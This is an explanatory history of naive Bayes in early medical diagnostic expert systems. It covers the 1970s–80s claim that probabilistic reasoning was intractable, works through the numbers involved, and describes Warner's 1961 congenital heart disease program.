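# Naive Bayes in Early Expert Systems and the Claim That Probabilistic Reasoning Was Intractable

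## Diagnosis as a probability problem

Medical diagnosis is reasoning under uncertainty. A physician whose patient has a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray has to judge which disease is responsible, although each sign occurs in several diseases and some occur in healthy people. Probability theory is the mathematics of such judgements, and from about 1960 researchers wrote programs that used it to diagnose patients. Some of these programs did well, yet most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) during the 1970s and early 1980s regarded probability as unusable for this kind of reasoning. It then became one of their standard tools within about a decade.

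Simon Parsons, writing from outside the probability camp, described the change in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (1994). In 1985, mainstream opinion held that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. By 1993, the supporters of probability whom Parsons overheard at a conference thought the method was universally accepted and took little computation on real problems. Supporters were likely to think this, and Parsons himself had the milder impression that the rival camps had decided to respect each other. But the wider field also moved toward probability. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, emphasized probabilistic methods and, according to the Communications of the ACM history column *Between the Booms*, quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

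Bayes' theorem, the formula at the centre of the dispute, has not changed since the eighteenth century. The claim that probabilistic reasoning was intractable was therefore either wrong from the start or right until someone found a way around the problem. Which is true depends on what each objector meant, since they did not all mean the same thing.

### One disease, one test

Suppose that one person in a hundred has a certain disease. A test for it comes back positive for 90 per cent of people who have the disease and 5 per cent of people who do not. If a patient tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

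The disease is a hypothesis, a possible answer that the physician or program weighs. The positive result is a finding, which is any observed symptom, sign or test result. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the findings, here 1 per cent. The posterior, which the patient wants to know, is the probability after considering them.

One way to get it is to write down the probability of every combination of disease and test result:

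| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| No disease | 0.0495 | 0.9405 |

This table gives the joint distribution of the two variables, which is enough to calculate any probability involving them. The patient tested positive, so only the left-hand column matters. The disease accounts for 0.0090 of that column's total of 0.0585, which makes the posterior about 15 per cent. That is far below the 90 per cent that the test's sensitivity might suggest. Healthy people outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so they produce most of the positive results.

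Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table. Writing D for the disease, T for the positive test, and P(D | T) for the probability of D given T:

P(D | T) = P(T | D) × P(D) / P(T)

The top line is 0.90 × 0.01. The bottom line, the overall probability of a positive test, is the sum of 0.90 × 0.01 from the sick and 0.05 × 0.99 from the healthy. With twenty possible diseases instead of one, the sum has a term for each. This works only if the list of hypotheses is complete. Szolovits (1995) warned in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* that a program that assumes a complete list will misdiagnose a patient whose disease is not on it, and that adding "other" to the list is awkward because nobody can say how common "other" is or what symptoms it produces.

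The same calculation is easier in odds. A positive result is 18 times as probable in a patient with the disease as in one without it (0.90 against 0.05), and this ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15 per cent.

The posterior depends heavily on the prior. In a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the disease, the same positive result means a posterior of 82 per cent. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) gave the real example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common, and Hodgkin's disease, which is rather rare. The two can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so a diagnosis that ignores how common they are may well be wrong. They also explained why it often makes sense to record how likely a disease is to cause a finding, then use Bayes'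 theorem to infer the disease from the finding. How often a disease causes a symptom reflects the disease's mechanism and tends to be similar across hospitals, while how strongly the symptom indicates the disease depends on what other illnesses are present in the population.

Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first. Across the whole population, a positive on the first raises the chance of a positive on the second from about 6 to 18 per cent, but only because it raises the chance that the person is ill. Among people who have the disease, the first result may give no information about the second. If the same holds among people without the disease, the two findings are conditionally independent given the disease, an idea central to most of the later argument. As Szolovits put it, the findings have no connection except through the disease that causes them. Under this assumption,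 the physician can multiply the odds by 18 again, and the posterior rises to 77 per cent.

Now suppose the laboratory reran the first test on the same sample, and that a rerun always repeats the first result, errors included. The second positive then adds no information, so the posterior should stay at 15 per cent, but a program that assumed conditional independence would still report 77 per cent. Naive Bayes, which the early diagnostic programs used, makes that assumption for every finding and also assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases.

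### The first diagnostic programs

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed treating diagnosis this way in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science* in 1959. They combined three theories that few clinicians then knew: symbolic logic, to find which diseases are consistent with the findings; probability, to rank the diseases that remain; and value theory, to choose a treatment when its outcome is uncertain. Their article analyzed how physicians reason and had no working diagnostic system behind it, but others soon built one. In 1961 Homer Warner and colleagues published an application of Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease.

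Henrion and colleagues describe the earliest work on diagnostic expert systems as explicitly Bayesian. The column in Communications of the ACM states flatly that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. That may be fair for the dominant approaches, but diagnosis was an exception, at least at the start.

An expert system is a program that applies the recorded knowledge of specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosis. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) divided such a program into two main parts, a knowledge base, which holds the facts and associations of the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. (MYCIN was their own program, which gave advice on bacterial infections.) They date the general use of the term to about 1975, so the first Bayesian programs were called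 expert systems only in retrospect. By their definition, an expert system had to solve complex problems as well as an expert does, be understandable, and take in new knowledge easily. Critics of the Bayesian programs complained mostly about the last two requirements, saying that physicians could not easily follow a numerical argument and that specialists' knowledge was hard to put into the form the formula required.

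### Three meanings of "intractable"

Henrion and colleagues report that many AI researchers lost interest in decision theory, which adds preferences to probability theory, partly because they thought it "hopelessly intractable". The word "intractable" covered at least three different complaints.

One difficulty is that the probabilities may be impossible to obtain. Each one has to come from counted cases or from an expert's judgement (getting it from judgement is called elicitation), and for most combinations of disease and symptom there may be neither a file of cases nor an expert with a firm opinion. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams's chapter in the book on MYCIN, named the lack of adequate data as the main practical difficulty in using Bayes' theorem.

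Another is that the joint distribution is too large to store. The one above has four entries, and each further yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so a realistic list of diseases and symptoms needs more entries than any memory can hold.

The remaining objection is about computation time. Even with every probability known and stored, computing a posterior may require summing so many terms that the answer comes too late to be useful.

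These problems are separate, though they are easy to confuse because a huge table is hard to fill, hard to store and slow to add up. For a new test of a rare disease, the table has only four cells and the arithmetic takes seconds, but nobody knows the probabilities that belong in them. By contrast, the joint distribution for forty tosses of a fair coin has about a trillion entries, but we can specify them all by saying that every sequence is equally probable, so there is nothing to measure and almost nothing to store.

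A Bayesian network is a graph whose missing arrows show which variables are independent of which, and it can represent a very large joint distribution with a modest number of small tables. Even with this compact description, Szolovits notes, exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

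So a remedy for one complaint may not address another. Better hospital records make the numbers easier to obtain but don't speed up the calculation, and a faster algorithm still needs those numbers. It also matters which complaint a critic was making. Parsons attributes worries about both data and computation to the mainstream of 1985, whereas Adams's complaint was chiefly about data.

Henrion and colleagues also mention the charge that probability was "inadequate for expressing the rich structure of human knowledge". A critic could make this objection even if data were unlimited and computers infinitely fast.

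### Counts and degrees of belief

Whether anyone can obtain the probabilities depends partly on what a probability is. Under the frequency interpretation, it is a property of a population of similar events, such as the share of appendicitis patients who have a fever. It is unknown until someone counts the cases, so a program that covers many rare diseases can't be given its probabilities until the records exist. Under the degree-of-belief interpretation (also called subjective or Bayesian), a probability is how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. It can therefore apply to events that belong to no obvious series, such as Henrion and colleagues' example of the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000. A specialist's estimate that a symptom occurs in about a third of cases is also a valid probability under this interpretation.

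The two readings tend to agree in the long run, since someone who keeps updating a belief with Bayes' theorem will normally end up close to the observed frequency. Szolovits describes a simple way to move from belief to frequency, which he credits to the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The expert states each probability as a count of imaginary cases, with a larger count showing more confidence. Estimates of 1 in 2 and 500 in 1,000 are the same probability, but one real case that goes the other way lowers the first to 1 in 3 and the second only to 500 in 1,001.

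Henrion and colleagues called it a common misapprehension that probabilistic methods apply only where data are plentiful, and blamed introductory courses for rarely making the distinction clear. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman similarly argued in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985) that rival schemes for handling uncertainty had grown up to fill a gap that existed only if probabilities were read as frequencies. This is a good answer to the complaint that there are no numbers, but a weaker one to the complaint that the numbers are poor, because an expert's guess may be legitimate and still be wrong. Henrion and colleagues accept that subjective judgements can be unreliable. Only tests can settle how much such errors affect the final diagnosis.

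### From 1959 to the early 1990s

The main events fall in this order:

- 1959: Ledley and Lusted describe diagnosis in terms of logic, probability and value.
- 1961: Warner and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease.
- 1968: Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett publish a Bayesian program for heart disease.
- 1972: F. T. de Dombal and colleagues publish one for acute abdominal pain.
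- Early 1970s: enthusiasm for the Bayesian programs fades, and work begins at Stanford on MYCIN, which reasons with if-then rules and its own scores in place of probabilities.
- 1979: Richard Duda and colleagues describe PROSPECTOR, a rule-based adviser for geologists looking for mineral deposits.
- Early 1980s: Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Pearl's students work out how to calculate with Bayesian networks.
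- 1985: supporters of probability hold their first workshop on uncertainty in AI.
- 1988: Pearl publishes the book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and Steffen Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter publish a method for exact calculation in networks.
- 1990: Gregory Cooper proves that exact calculation is NP-hard in general.

The year 1985 is a convenient dividing point because the objection met organised opposition that year. The workshop took place in Los Angeles in July. At a large international AI conference the same year, Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argued that the many competing schemes for uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". In December Pearl gave a paper titled "How to Do with Probabilities What People Say You Can't". Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), a memoir of one of the workshop's speakers,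 also places the turning point in 1985, at least for the United States.

Neither the mathematics nor the field's general opinion changed that year, though. Geneticists tracing traits through family trees had understood special cases of the network calculation by the mid-1970s, and most AI researchers took a good while longer to change their minds. As late as 1991, Eugene Charniak wrote *Bayesian Networks without Tears* as an introduction for colleagues with little background in probability. Bayesian networks were by then popular among specialists in uncertainty, but Charniak remarked that they had not spread much further, probably because they were not that easy to understand.

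## The objection that probability needs too many numbers

*The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (Charniak, 1983) lists the usual reasons medical AI researchers gave in the early 1980s for rejecting Bayes' theorem. They argued that the method in its pure form would need "an impossible number of statistical parameters", and that the only way to avoid this was to assume that findings were statistically independent, which they considered absurd.

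This objection is fairly strong. Findings are often related even among patients with the same disease. Of two people with pneumonia, for example, the one with the higher fever will probably have the faster pulse. A program that accounts for such relations needs the probability of each combination of findings in each disease, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no finding. A program that ignores them needs far fewer numbers, but it may count the same evidence twice, as with the rerun test in the previous section. So the designer seems to have to choose between a correct program that nobody can supply with numbers and a workable one that gives wrong answers.

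### Ten diseases and five tests

In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medical Diagnosis* (1978), a review of the medical AI programs of the time, the computer scientist Peter Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker worked out the numbers for a small case with ten competing hypotheses and five tests, each either positive or negative. The physician may want an opinion after any number of tests, so the program needs the probability of every possible set of results, complete or partial, under each hypothesis.

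Suppose that the order of the tests matters, as it would if an exercise test changed a blood pressure reading taken straight afterwards. After one test there are 5 × 2 = 10 possibilities, because any of the five tests could have come first and each has two results. After two tests there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible orders and four possible pairs of results, which makes 80. If the order doesn't matter, the 20 orders shrink to 10 pairs of tests, and the 80 possibilities to 40. The rest follow in the same way:

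| Tests done | Possibilities if order matters | Possibilities if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 60 × 8 = 480 | 10 × 8 = 80 |
| 4 | 120 × 16 = 1,920 | 5 × 16 = 80 |
| 5 | 120 × 32 = 3,840 | 1 × 32 = 32 |
| Total | 6,330 | 242 |

The program needs each of these probabilities for each of the ten diseases, or 63,300 conditional probabilities if order matters and 2,420 if it does not. If the results are conditionally independent given the disease, it needs only the probability of each result of each test in each disease, which is 5 × 2 × 10 = 100.

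For n diseases and m tests with r possible results each, the general formulas are:

- order matters: n × the sum, for k from 1 to m, of r^k × m! / (m − k)!
- order does not matter: n × ((r + 1)^m − 1)
- results conditionally independent: n × m × r

The middle formula is shorter because each test has r + 1 possible states, counting "not done yet". The −1 removes the case in which the physician has done no tests. Adding a sixth test to Szolovits and Pauker's example would raise the three figures to 759,720, 7,280 and 120.

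Both totals include redundant numbers. The probability of a positive result fixes the probability of a negative one, so 50 numbers are enough instead of 100. Many of the 2,420 are redundant too. For example, the probability that the first test is positive is the sum of the probabilities of the 16 complete sets of results in which it is positive. Each disease therefore requires only the probabilities of the 32 complete sets, and 31 of these determine the last because they all add up to one. That reduces 2,420 to 310. Without independence, however, the total still grows exponentially with the number of tests. With twenty tests instead of five, the minimum is 200 numbers with independence and more than ten million without it.

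### Patients with several diseases

Szolovits and Pauker's example was generous in treating the hypotheses as competitors, since real patients can have two diseases at once. Henrion and colleagues give the count without that restriction. If each of n diseases may be present or absent, there are 2^n possible diagnoses, including perfect health. Under each diagnosis, m yes-or-no findings can turn out in 2^m ways, and all but one of these need a number. The total is

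2^n × (2^m − 1)

conditional probabilities, plus 2^n − 1 priors for the diagnoses themselves. For ten diseases and twenty findings, that is 1,024 × 1,048,575 = 1,073,740,800 conditional probabilities and 1,023 priors.

The two assumptions of naive Bayes, one disease per patient and conditionally independent findings, bring this down. For the same ten diseases and twenty findings, the number of conditional probabilities under each combination of assumptions is:

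| | Findings may be related | Findings conditionally independent |
|---|---|---|
| Several diseases possible | 1,073,740,800 | 20,480 |
| One disease only | 10,485,750 | 200 |

The independence assumption alone cuts the total by a factor of more than 50,000, while the one-disease assumption alone cuts it by a factor of about 100. Independence has the larger effect partly because the example has more findings than diseases, but that is probably true of most diagnostic problems. A critic who could show that independence was untenable would therefore have seriously undermined the early programs.

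### Where the numbers would come from

Hospital records are the obvious source for these numbers. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records for one of the ten diseases, with all twenty findings noted in each. That is plenty for estimating how often each finding occurs by itself. If a finding occurs in a third of cases, the estimate will usually be right to within one percentage point. But twenty findings have more than a million possible combinations, so at least 99 per cent of the combinations will have no record. A combination with no record might be impossible, or the hospital might just not have seen such a patient yet. Ten times as many records would still leave at least 90 per cent of the combinations without one.

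Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan doubted that hospitals could supply even the simpler counts. In *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975), where they explained why MYCIN did not use Bayes' theorem, they quoted the psychologist Ward Edwards. People who knew medical records had told Edwards that, even in the most sophisticated hospital, it was next to impossible to find out how often one symptom went with one diagnosis, and they wouldn't even discuss groups of symptoms. Edwards added that old records are of limited use because diseases change, as influenza does from year to year. Physicians also make errors in observing symptoms, and more in diagnosing diseases, and these errors remain in the statistics. Finally, a new treatment can change the disease categories even if the diseases stay the same, because doctors classify illnesses partly by the treatments available.

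Most of these difficulties affect the probability of a single symptom in a single disease, whatever the number of combinations, so assuming independence does not remove them. Edwards had proposed systems in which people judged the likelihood ratios and a computer combined them using Bayes' theorem, so the remarks are better read as a case for using expert judgement than as a case against probability.

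Shortliffe and Buchanan did consider expert judgement. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the later book on MYCIN, Bayes' theorem was their first model for combining the weights on the program's rules, and they came to reject a purely probabilistic reading only gradually. One obstacle was that MYCIN's experts stated how strongly a finding suggested a disease, whereas Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the finding given the disease. The experts would have had to supply the inverse of every rule. The other obstacle was that findings interact, so the experts would also have had to state how the probability of each finding changed in the presence of the others, which meant describing the relations among all the rules. Shortliffe and Buchanan thought this unworkable for a program with many hypotheses, even if the experts gave only subjective opinions.

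The complaint about direction seems the weaker of the two. Inverting the rules adds only about one number per rule, and Henrion and colleagues argued that experts often find it easier to reason from the disease to the finding. Interactions are a much bigger problem, because four hundred rules form 79,800 pairs, not counting groups of three. This is Szolovits and Pauker's count applied to rules instead of tests, and it also assumes that any of them might interact with any other.

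Other researchers tried to get around the shortage of numbers. Some, including Anthony Gorry, asked experienced physicians for their estimates. Others replaced Bayes' theorem with discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum of findings that best separates one group of patients from another. Even with full independence, a naive Bayes program that covers much of medicine, with say 500 diseases and 1,000 findings, needs half a million conditional probabilities.

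### Critics who wanted something other than numbers

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had raised a more general version of the data objection in 1969, before work on MYCIN began. They were designing a logical language in which a program could reason about actions and their results. They agreed that the language would eventually have to allow statements about probabilities, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They did not see how to give a sentence containing "all" or "some" a number that matched how strongly people believed it. They also pointed out that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available. A formalism that required such numbers would therefore be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning that nobody could use it in practice to express the facts they had.

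McCarthy and Hayes suggested using qualitative words instead of numerical probabilities. Normally, for example, a person who dials a telephone number ends up talking to whoever lives there. The call can fail because the telephone company printed the wrong number, because the system is out of order, or for other reasons that no programmer could list in full. McCarthy and Hayes wanted the program to assume the normal result unless it had conflicting information, and to label the conclusion "probably".

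This proposal doesn't account for the way doubts accumulate. Under one of McCarthy and Hayes's rules, a conclusion that follows from several statements is probable if each of the statements is probable. But if ten independent statements each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 35 per cent. A program that labels statements as probable without using numbers can't track this decline. McCarthy and Hayes foresaw that their program might end up labelling a contradiction as probable, and they wanted this to set off a search for its source. They also warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

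Gorry's criticism carries weight because Gorry had helped build one of the first Bayesian programs for heart disease. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that by the early 1970s Gorry had rejected both flowcharts and the older probabilistic methods. Henrion and colleagues cite Gorry's 1973 paper among those that attributed the difficulty of encoding expertise and explaining results to a mismatch between formal, quantitative inference and the informal, qualitative way people reason. If that is right, supplying all the missing probabilities would not have solved these problems.

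A decade later, in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, Doyle (1983) combined the complaints about obtaining numbers and explaining them. One example was a rule for an investment adviser that if the client is in the 50 per cent income bracket and studies the market carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for investing in high technology. Doyle observed that an expert will readily supply the if-then part of such a rule but may try to avoid committing to 0.8 or any other number. The expert's answer may also vary with the day of the week, their mood or the previous question. When designers deliberately changed the numbers in their systems by less than 30 per cent, most of the systems performed just as well. Doyle concluded that the numbers did not mean what they seemed to mean.

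That last finding also supports the opposite conclusion, because if changing 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't affect the advice, a hesitant expert's rough guess may be good enough and there is much less need for accurate probabilities. The program would still need just as many numbers, though. Doyle's evidence also has limited bearing on probability itself, because Doyle grouped all numerical schemes together as "Bayesianism" and used MYCIN, whose scores were not probabilities, as the standard of comparison.

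Doyle proposed to replace the number on each rule with a list of exceptions. A rule would have the form "A without B gives C", and the program would conclude C if it had concluded A and had not concluded B. On this view, an expert who gives a rule a strength of only 0.3 knows of many exceptions to it but hasn't listed them. Since nobody can think of every exception in advance, the expert would add them as the program made mistakes on test cases. Doyle expected this to take no more work overall than a numerical system, because improving a numerical system means analysing the same troublesome cases.

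Doyle also showed how to recover degrees of belief from such rules. A set of rules may permit several sets of conclusions, and each additional conclusion halves the weight of the set that contains it. In a medical version of Doyle's abstract example, the rules permit three sets: the patient has no infection; the patient has an infection and it is bacterial; the patient has an infection and it is not bacterial. The first set contains one conclusion and the others contain two, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1. Belief in an infection is therefore one half, and belief in a bacterial infection is one quarter.

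These fractions depend only on how the rules are written, so they would be the same in an intensive care ward and in a school, although infections are much more common in the ward. Doyle admitted that the approach had no complete answer for objective probabilities, such as those from physical measurement. The scheme avoided numerical judgements, but Doyle said that considerable theoretical work was still needed to find out which of these degrees of belief a program could feasibly compute.

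### Numbers or computing time

Most of these authors were complaining about obtaining the numbers, not about computing time. In Szolovits and Pauker's example, once the table of 2,420 probabilities exists, finding the posterior after any set of results is easy enough to do by hand. The program looks up one number for each disease, multiplies it by that disease's prior and divides each of the ten products by their sum. But an expert who supplied one probability a minute would need 40 hours to fill the table, and about half a year of full-time work to fill the version with 63,300 entries.

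Henrion and colleagues describe the general Bayesian scheme as complex both to assess and to compute, and say it becomes impractical beyond two or three hypotheses and findings. With three of each, it needs 56 conditional probabilities and 7 priors. Even an early computer could handle 63 numbers, so the limit must come mainly from the difficulty of assessing them.

McCarthy and Hayes, Edwards, and Shortliffe and Buchanan were all clearly concerned with obtaining the numbers. So were Szolovits and Pauker, who recalled arguing that someone would have to estimate a vast number of joint probabilities. Doyle also complained about elicitation, and worried about explanation as well. Gorry fits least well, because his complaint that probability doesn't match human reasoning is about what probability can express.

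Storage and computing time do become obstacles in larger problems. An expert supplying one number a minute, day and night, would need about 2,000 years to provide the billion probabilities for ten diseases that can occur together and twenty findings. At four bytes each, those probabilities would fill more than four gigabytes, far beyond the main memory of any computer of the 1970s. If forty diseases can occur together, the calculation must sum over about a trillion possible diagnoses, even if the findings are independent. None of these critics based their objection on this calculation. That doesn't prove they thought it would be easy, since critics who couldn't obtain the probabilities had little reason to ask how long it would take to process them.

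The worry about data outlasted the rest of the objection. About fifteen years after their 1978 paper, Szolovits and Pauker had changed their minds about whether probability was practical, but they still thought the lack of easily accessible clinical data was perhaps the greatest limitation on computer support for medical decisions.

### The premise about the full table

The critics were right that a joint distribution over N yes-or-no variables has 2^N − 1 independent entries, and that all of them are needed if nothing is known about how the variables are related. But to conclude that probability is impractical, they also had to assume that a program must either have the full joint distribution or treat all the findings as independent. Henrion and colleagues call it a misconception that the two simplifying assumptions are essential to any Bayesian scheme.

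Many models fall between full independence and the full table. Suppose again that there are ten diseases, only one of which can be present, and twenty findings. The findings form ten related pairs, like fever and pulse, and each pair is independent of the others given the disease. Each pair has four possible combinations, so it needs three numbers per disease, and the total is 10 × 10 × 3 = 300. The full table would need more than ten million. Full independence would need 200, so allowing for the ten relations adds only 100 numbers.

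Whether real diseases and symptoms fit this pattern is a medical question that counting table entries can't answer. If every finding depended on every other in its own way, the critics would be right and the full table would be unavoidable. In their 1978 paper, Szolovits and Pauker contrasted the vast number of joint probabilities with an assumption of global independence that they considered clearly wrong. They later wrote that the insight of the early 1980s was that, even in a large network of diseases and symptoms, most are not directly related to most others.

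Szolovits and Pauker had already attempted something similar with the Present Illness Program, one of the systems in their review, which connected diseases and findings by causal and other links. They tried to give every item in the network a prior and every link a conditional probability, but the numbers constrained one another so tightly that the two could not find a consistent set of values. The one-test example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its prior and the test's two rates of positive results fix the overall share of positives at 5.85 per cent, so an expert who separately estimates that share at 10 per cent contradicts the other three numbers. The program had too many probabilities, and Szolovits and Pauker did not yet have a way to tell which ones to leave out.

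## How naive Bayes works, and the first heart-disease programs

The earlier Bayesian programs limited the number of probabilities in a crude way, by ignoring every relation between findings and every combination of diseases. The remaining probabilities fit in a table with a row for each disease and a column for each finding. In the 1960s, a group in Salt Lake City filled in such a table for congenital heart disease and tested it on patients.

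### Two assumptions and a product

Naive Bayes assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are independent given the disease. Szolovits considers the one-disease assumption only a minor problem for acute illnesses, because people seldom have two unrelated ones at once, but it is often wrong for chronic illnesses.

The two assumptions enter the derivation at different points. Call the diseases D1 to Dn, and let F stand for the whole set of findings f1 to fm. Bayes' theorem gives

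P(Di | F) = P(Di) × P(F | Di) / [sum over all diseases Dj of P(Dj) × P(F | Dj)]

The sum in the denominator requires that the list of diseases be complete and that no patient have more than one of them. The second requirement is the one-disease assumption.

The awkward term is P(F | Di), the probability of the whole set of findings in one disease. For two findings, the following is always true:

P(f1, f2 | Di) = P(f1 | Di) × P(f2 | f1, Di)

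The last factor is the probability of the second finding among patients who have both the disease and the first finding. Under the independence assumption the first finding makes no difference, so this factor becomes P(f2 | Di). The same step works for the third finding and all the others, which leaves a simple product:

P(Di | F) = P(Di) × P(f1 | Di) × … × P(fm | Di) / [the same product summed over all diseases]

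If a finding is absent, its factor is 1 − P(f | Di). If nobody has checked for it, the program leaves the factor out.

For n diseases and m yes-or-no findings, the formula needs m × n conditional probabilities and n − 1 priors. Henrion and colleagues give the total as m × n + n − 1, which is 209 numbers for ten diseases and twenty findings.

The table below is an invented example with three diseases and two findings, which needs eight numbers. The patient has both findings.

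| Disease | Prior | Probability of first finding | Probability of second finding | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.09 |

The three products add up to 0.224, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. Disease B was the most probable at the start, but both findings are much more common in A. If the second finding had been absent, the values in its column would have been 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and B would have remained slightly more probable than A, at 0.45 compared with 0.39.

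One can also apply the findings one at a time. After the first finding alone, the posteriors are 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. Using these as the priors for the second finding gives 0.75, 0.16 and 0.09 again. Szolovits notes that working this way lets one ask, between steps, which finding would be the most useful to look for next.

### Adding weights instead of multiplying

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. For one disease that is either present or absent, the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes

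log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the findings

In the one-test example from the first section, the prior odds were 1 to 99, and their base-10 logarithm is −2.00. The positive result has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it adds 1.26. The total of −0.74 corresponds to odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15 per cent, as before. A negative result would have added −0.98. Each finding therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if it favours the disease and negative if it counts against it.

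With several diseases, a finding's weight is fixed only for comparisons between two of them. In the invented example, the second finding always favours A over B by 0.7 to 0.3. Its weight for A against "not A" changes, because "not A" is a mixture of B and C, and the first finding changes their proportions. The likelihood ratio is 2.23 if the second finding is considered before the first and 2.13 if it is considered after. Szolovits remarks that a number of published papers mistakenly treated this ratio as constant.

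Addition suited the computers of the time, which took much longer to multiply than to add. Multiplying many probabilities also produces extremely small numbers. If a patient has ten findings that each occur in 2 per cent of cases of some disease, the product of their probabilities is about 10^−17, and a machine that keeps a fixed number of decimal places may round it to zero. The sum of their base-10 logarithms is about −17, which any machine can hold. A physician could also round the weights and add them on paper. According to Szolovits, many early medical programs added up scores, and the frequency score in one of them, Internist, is best understood as a scaled log likelihood ratio.

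### A table for congenital heart disease

Warner, Toronto and colleagues described the Salt Lake City program in 1961 in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. The program multiplied the probabilities directly, so it needed a computer with floating-point arithmetic, which stores the size of a number separately from its digits. The team chose congenital heart disease partly because physicians could check the diagnosis later, during surgery or by passing a thin tube into the heart (cardiac catheterisation).

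The table had 33 rows, one of them for a normal heart, and 50 columns for findings such as murmurs, breathlessness, electrocardiogram readings and age group. That made 1,650 conditional probabilities and 33 priors. Without the independence assumption, the table would have needed about 37 quadrillion numbers to cover every combination of 50 yes-or-no findings in each row.

The probabilities came from published studies and from the records of 1,035 patients referred to the group's laboratory. For rare defects without adequate statistics, the group estimated them from the defect's effect on circulation. The priors described patients referred to that laboratory, 10 per cent of whom turned out to have normal hearts. Warner and colleagues expected the priors and the age figures to differ at other laboratories, but thought the other probabilities should stay the same.

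The method assumes that each patient has only one disease, but heart defects often occur together. The table therefore gave common combinations their own rows, so that "atrial septal defect with pulmonary stenosis" was a separate disease from either defect alone. This works for a few combinations, but the number of possible rows doubles with each further defect. Later programs used other methods for patients with several diseases.

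A physician marked the patient's findings on a checklist, and the computer read them from a punched card and printed every disease with a probability above 1 per cent. An early version considered only the findings that were present, and one of Warner's patients shows why that was a mistake. The patient was over 20, tired easily and had a murmur and several other signs. From these alone, the program gave a 61 per cent probability to tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of defects that includes a hole between the lower chambers and a narrowed outlet to the lungs. When the program also included the absent findings, tetralogy fell to 11 per cent and isolated pulmonary stenosis, the narrowing without the hole, rose to 83 per cent. Surgery confirmed the stenosis.

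The table shows where part of this change comes from. In the more common form of tetralogy, only 30 per cent of patients have no cyanosis (blueness of the skin), compared with 97 per cent in the more common form of isolated stenosis. The absence of cyanosis therefore favours stenosis by about 3 to 1. The physician had not marked squatting or general breathlessness either, although the patient did become breathless when lying flat, a separate item on the checklist. The three absences together favour stenosis by about 11 to 1.

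### Findings that were not independent

Warner and colleagues knew that the independence assumption fails when one finding is directly linked to another, so they did not list findings separately if they always occurred together. For example, they made clubbing of the fingers part of the definition of severe cyanosis because the two occurred in the same patients. If they had listed clubbing separately, the program would have counted the same evidence twice.

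Other findings were mutually exclusive. A patient belongs to only one of the three age groups and can have only one of the four listed types of cyanosis. If one finding in such a set was present, the program used its probability and ignored the rest. If none was present, the program used one minus the sum of their probabilities.

Treating mutually exclusive symptoms as independent can cause a large error, as in the case of tricuspid atresia, a blocked valve on the right side of the heart. In the records, the four types of cyanosis have probabilities of 0.30, 0.65, 0.01 and 0.00 in this disease, so the probability of no cyanosis is 0.04. A program that treated the four types as independent would multiply 0.70 × 0.35 × 0.99 × 1.00 and get 0.24. It would therefore overestimate the probability of normal colour in a patient with the disease by a factor of six.

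These rules covered only findings that always or never occur together. Findings with weaker links, as breathlessness and tiring easily probably have, stayed in the list as separate items. The group had the impression that easy fatigue and four other items, including chest pain and fainting, hurt the diagnosis as often as they helped, and it blamed vague observations and poor statistics. Dependence among the findings could also have contributed, and a later section describes the errors it causes.

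Physicians filled in two checklists, one with only the timing and location of each murmur and the other with how its loudness changed during the heartbeat. The correct disease often received a higher probability with the more detailed list, but not consistently, because the extra features were hard to classify even with a sound recording.

### Comparing the program with physicians

The evidence in the 1961 article was thin. In the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information, but the article gave no percentages. Warner and colleagues also argued that any such test measured the quality of the table, since with correct data and accurate observations "the calculated probabilities will be correct". That is true only if the findings are independent given the disease, so a wrong answer could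 come from this assumption as easily as from the data.

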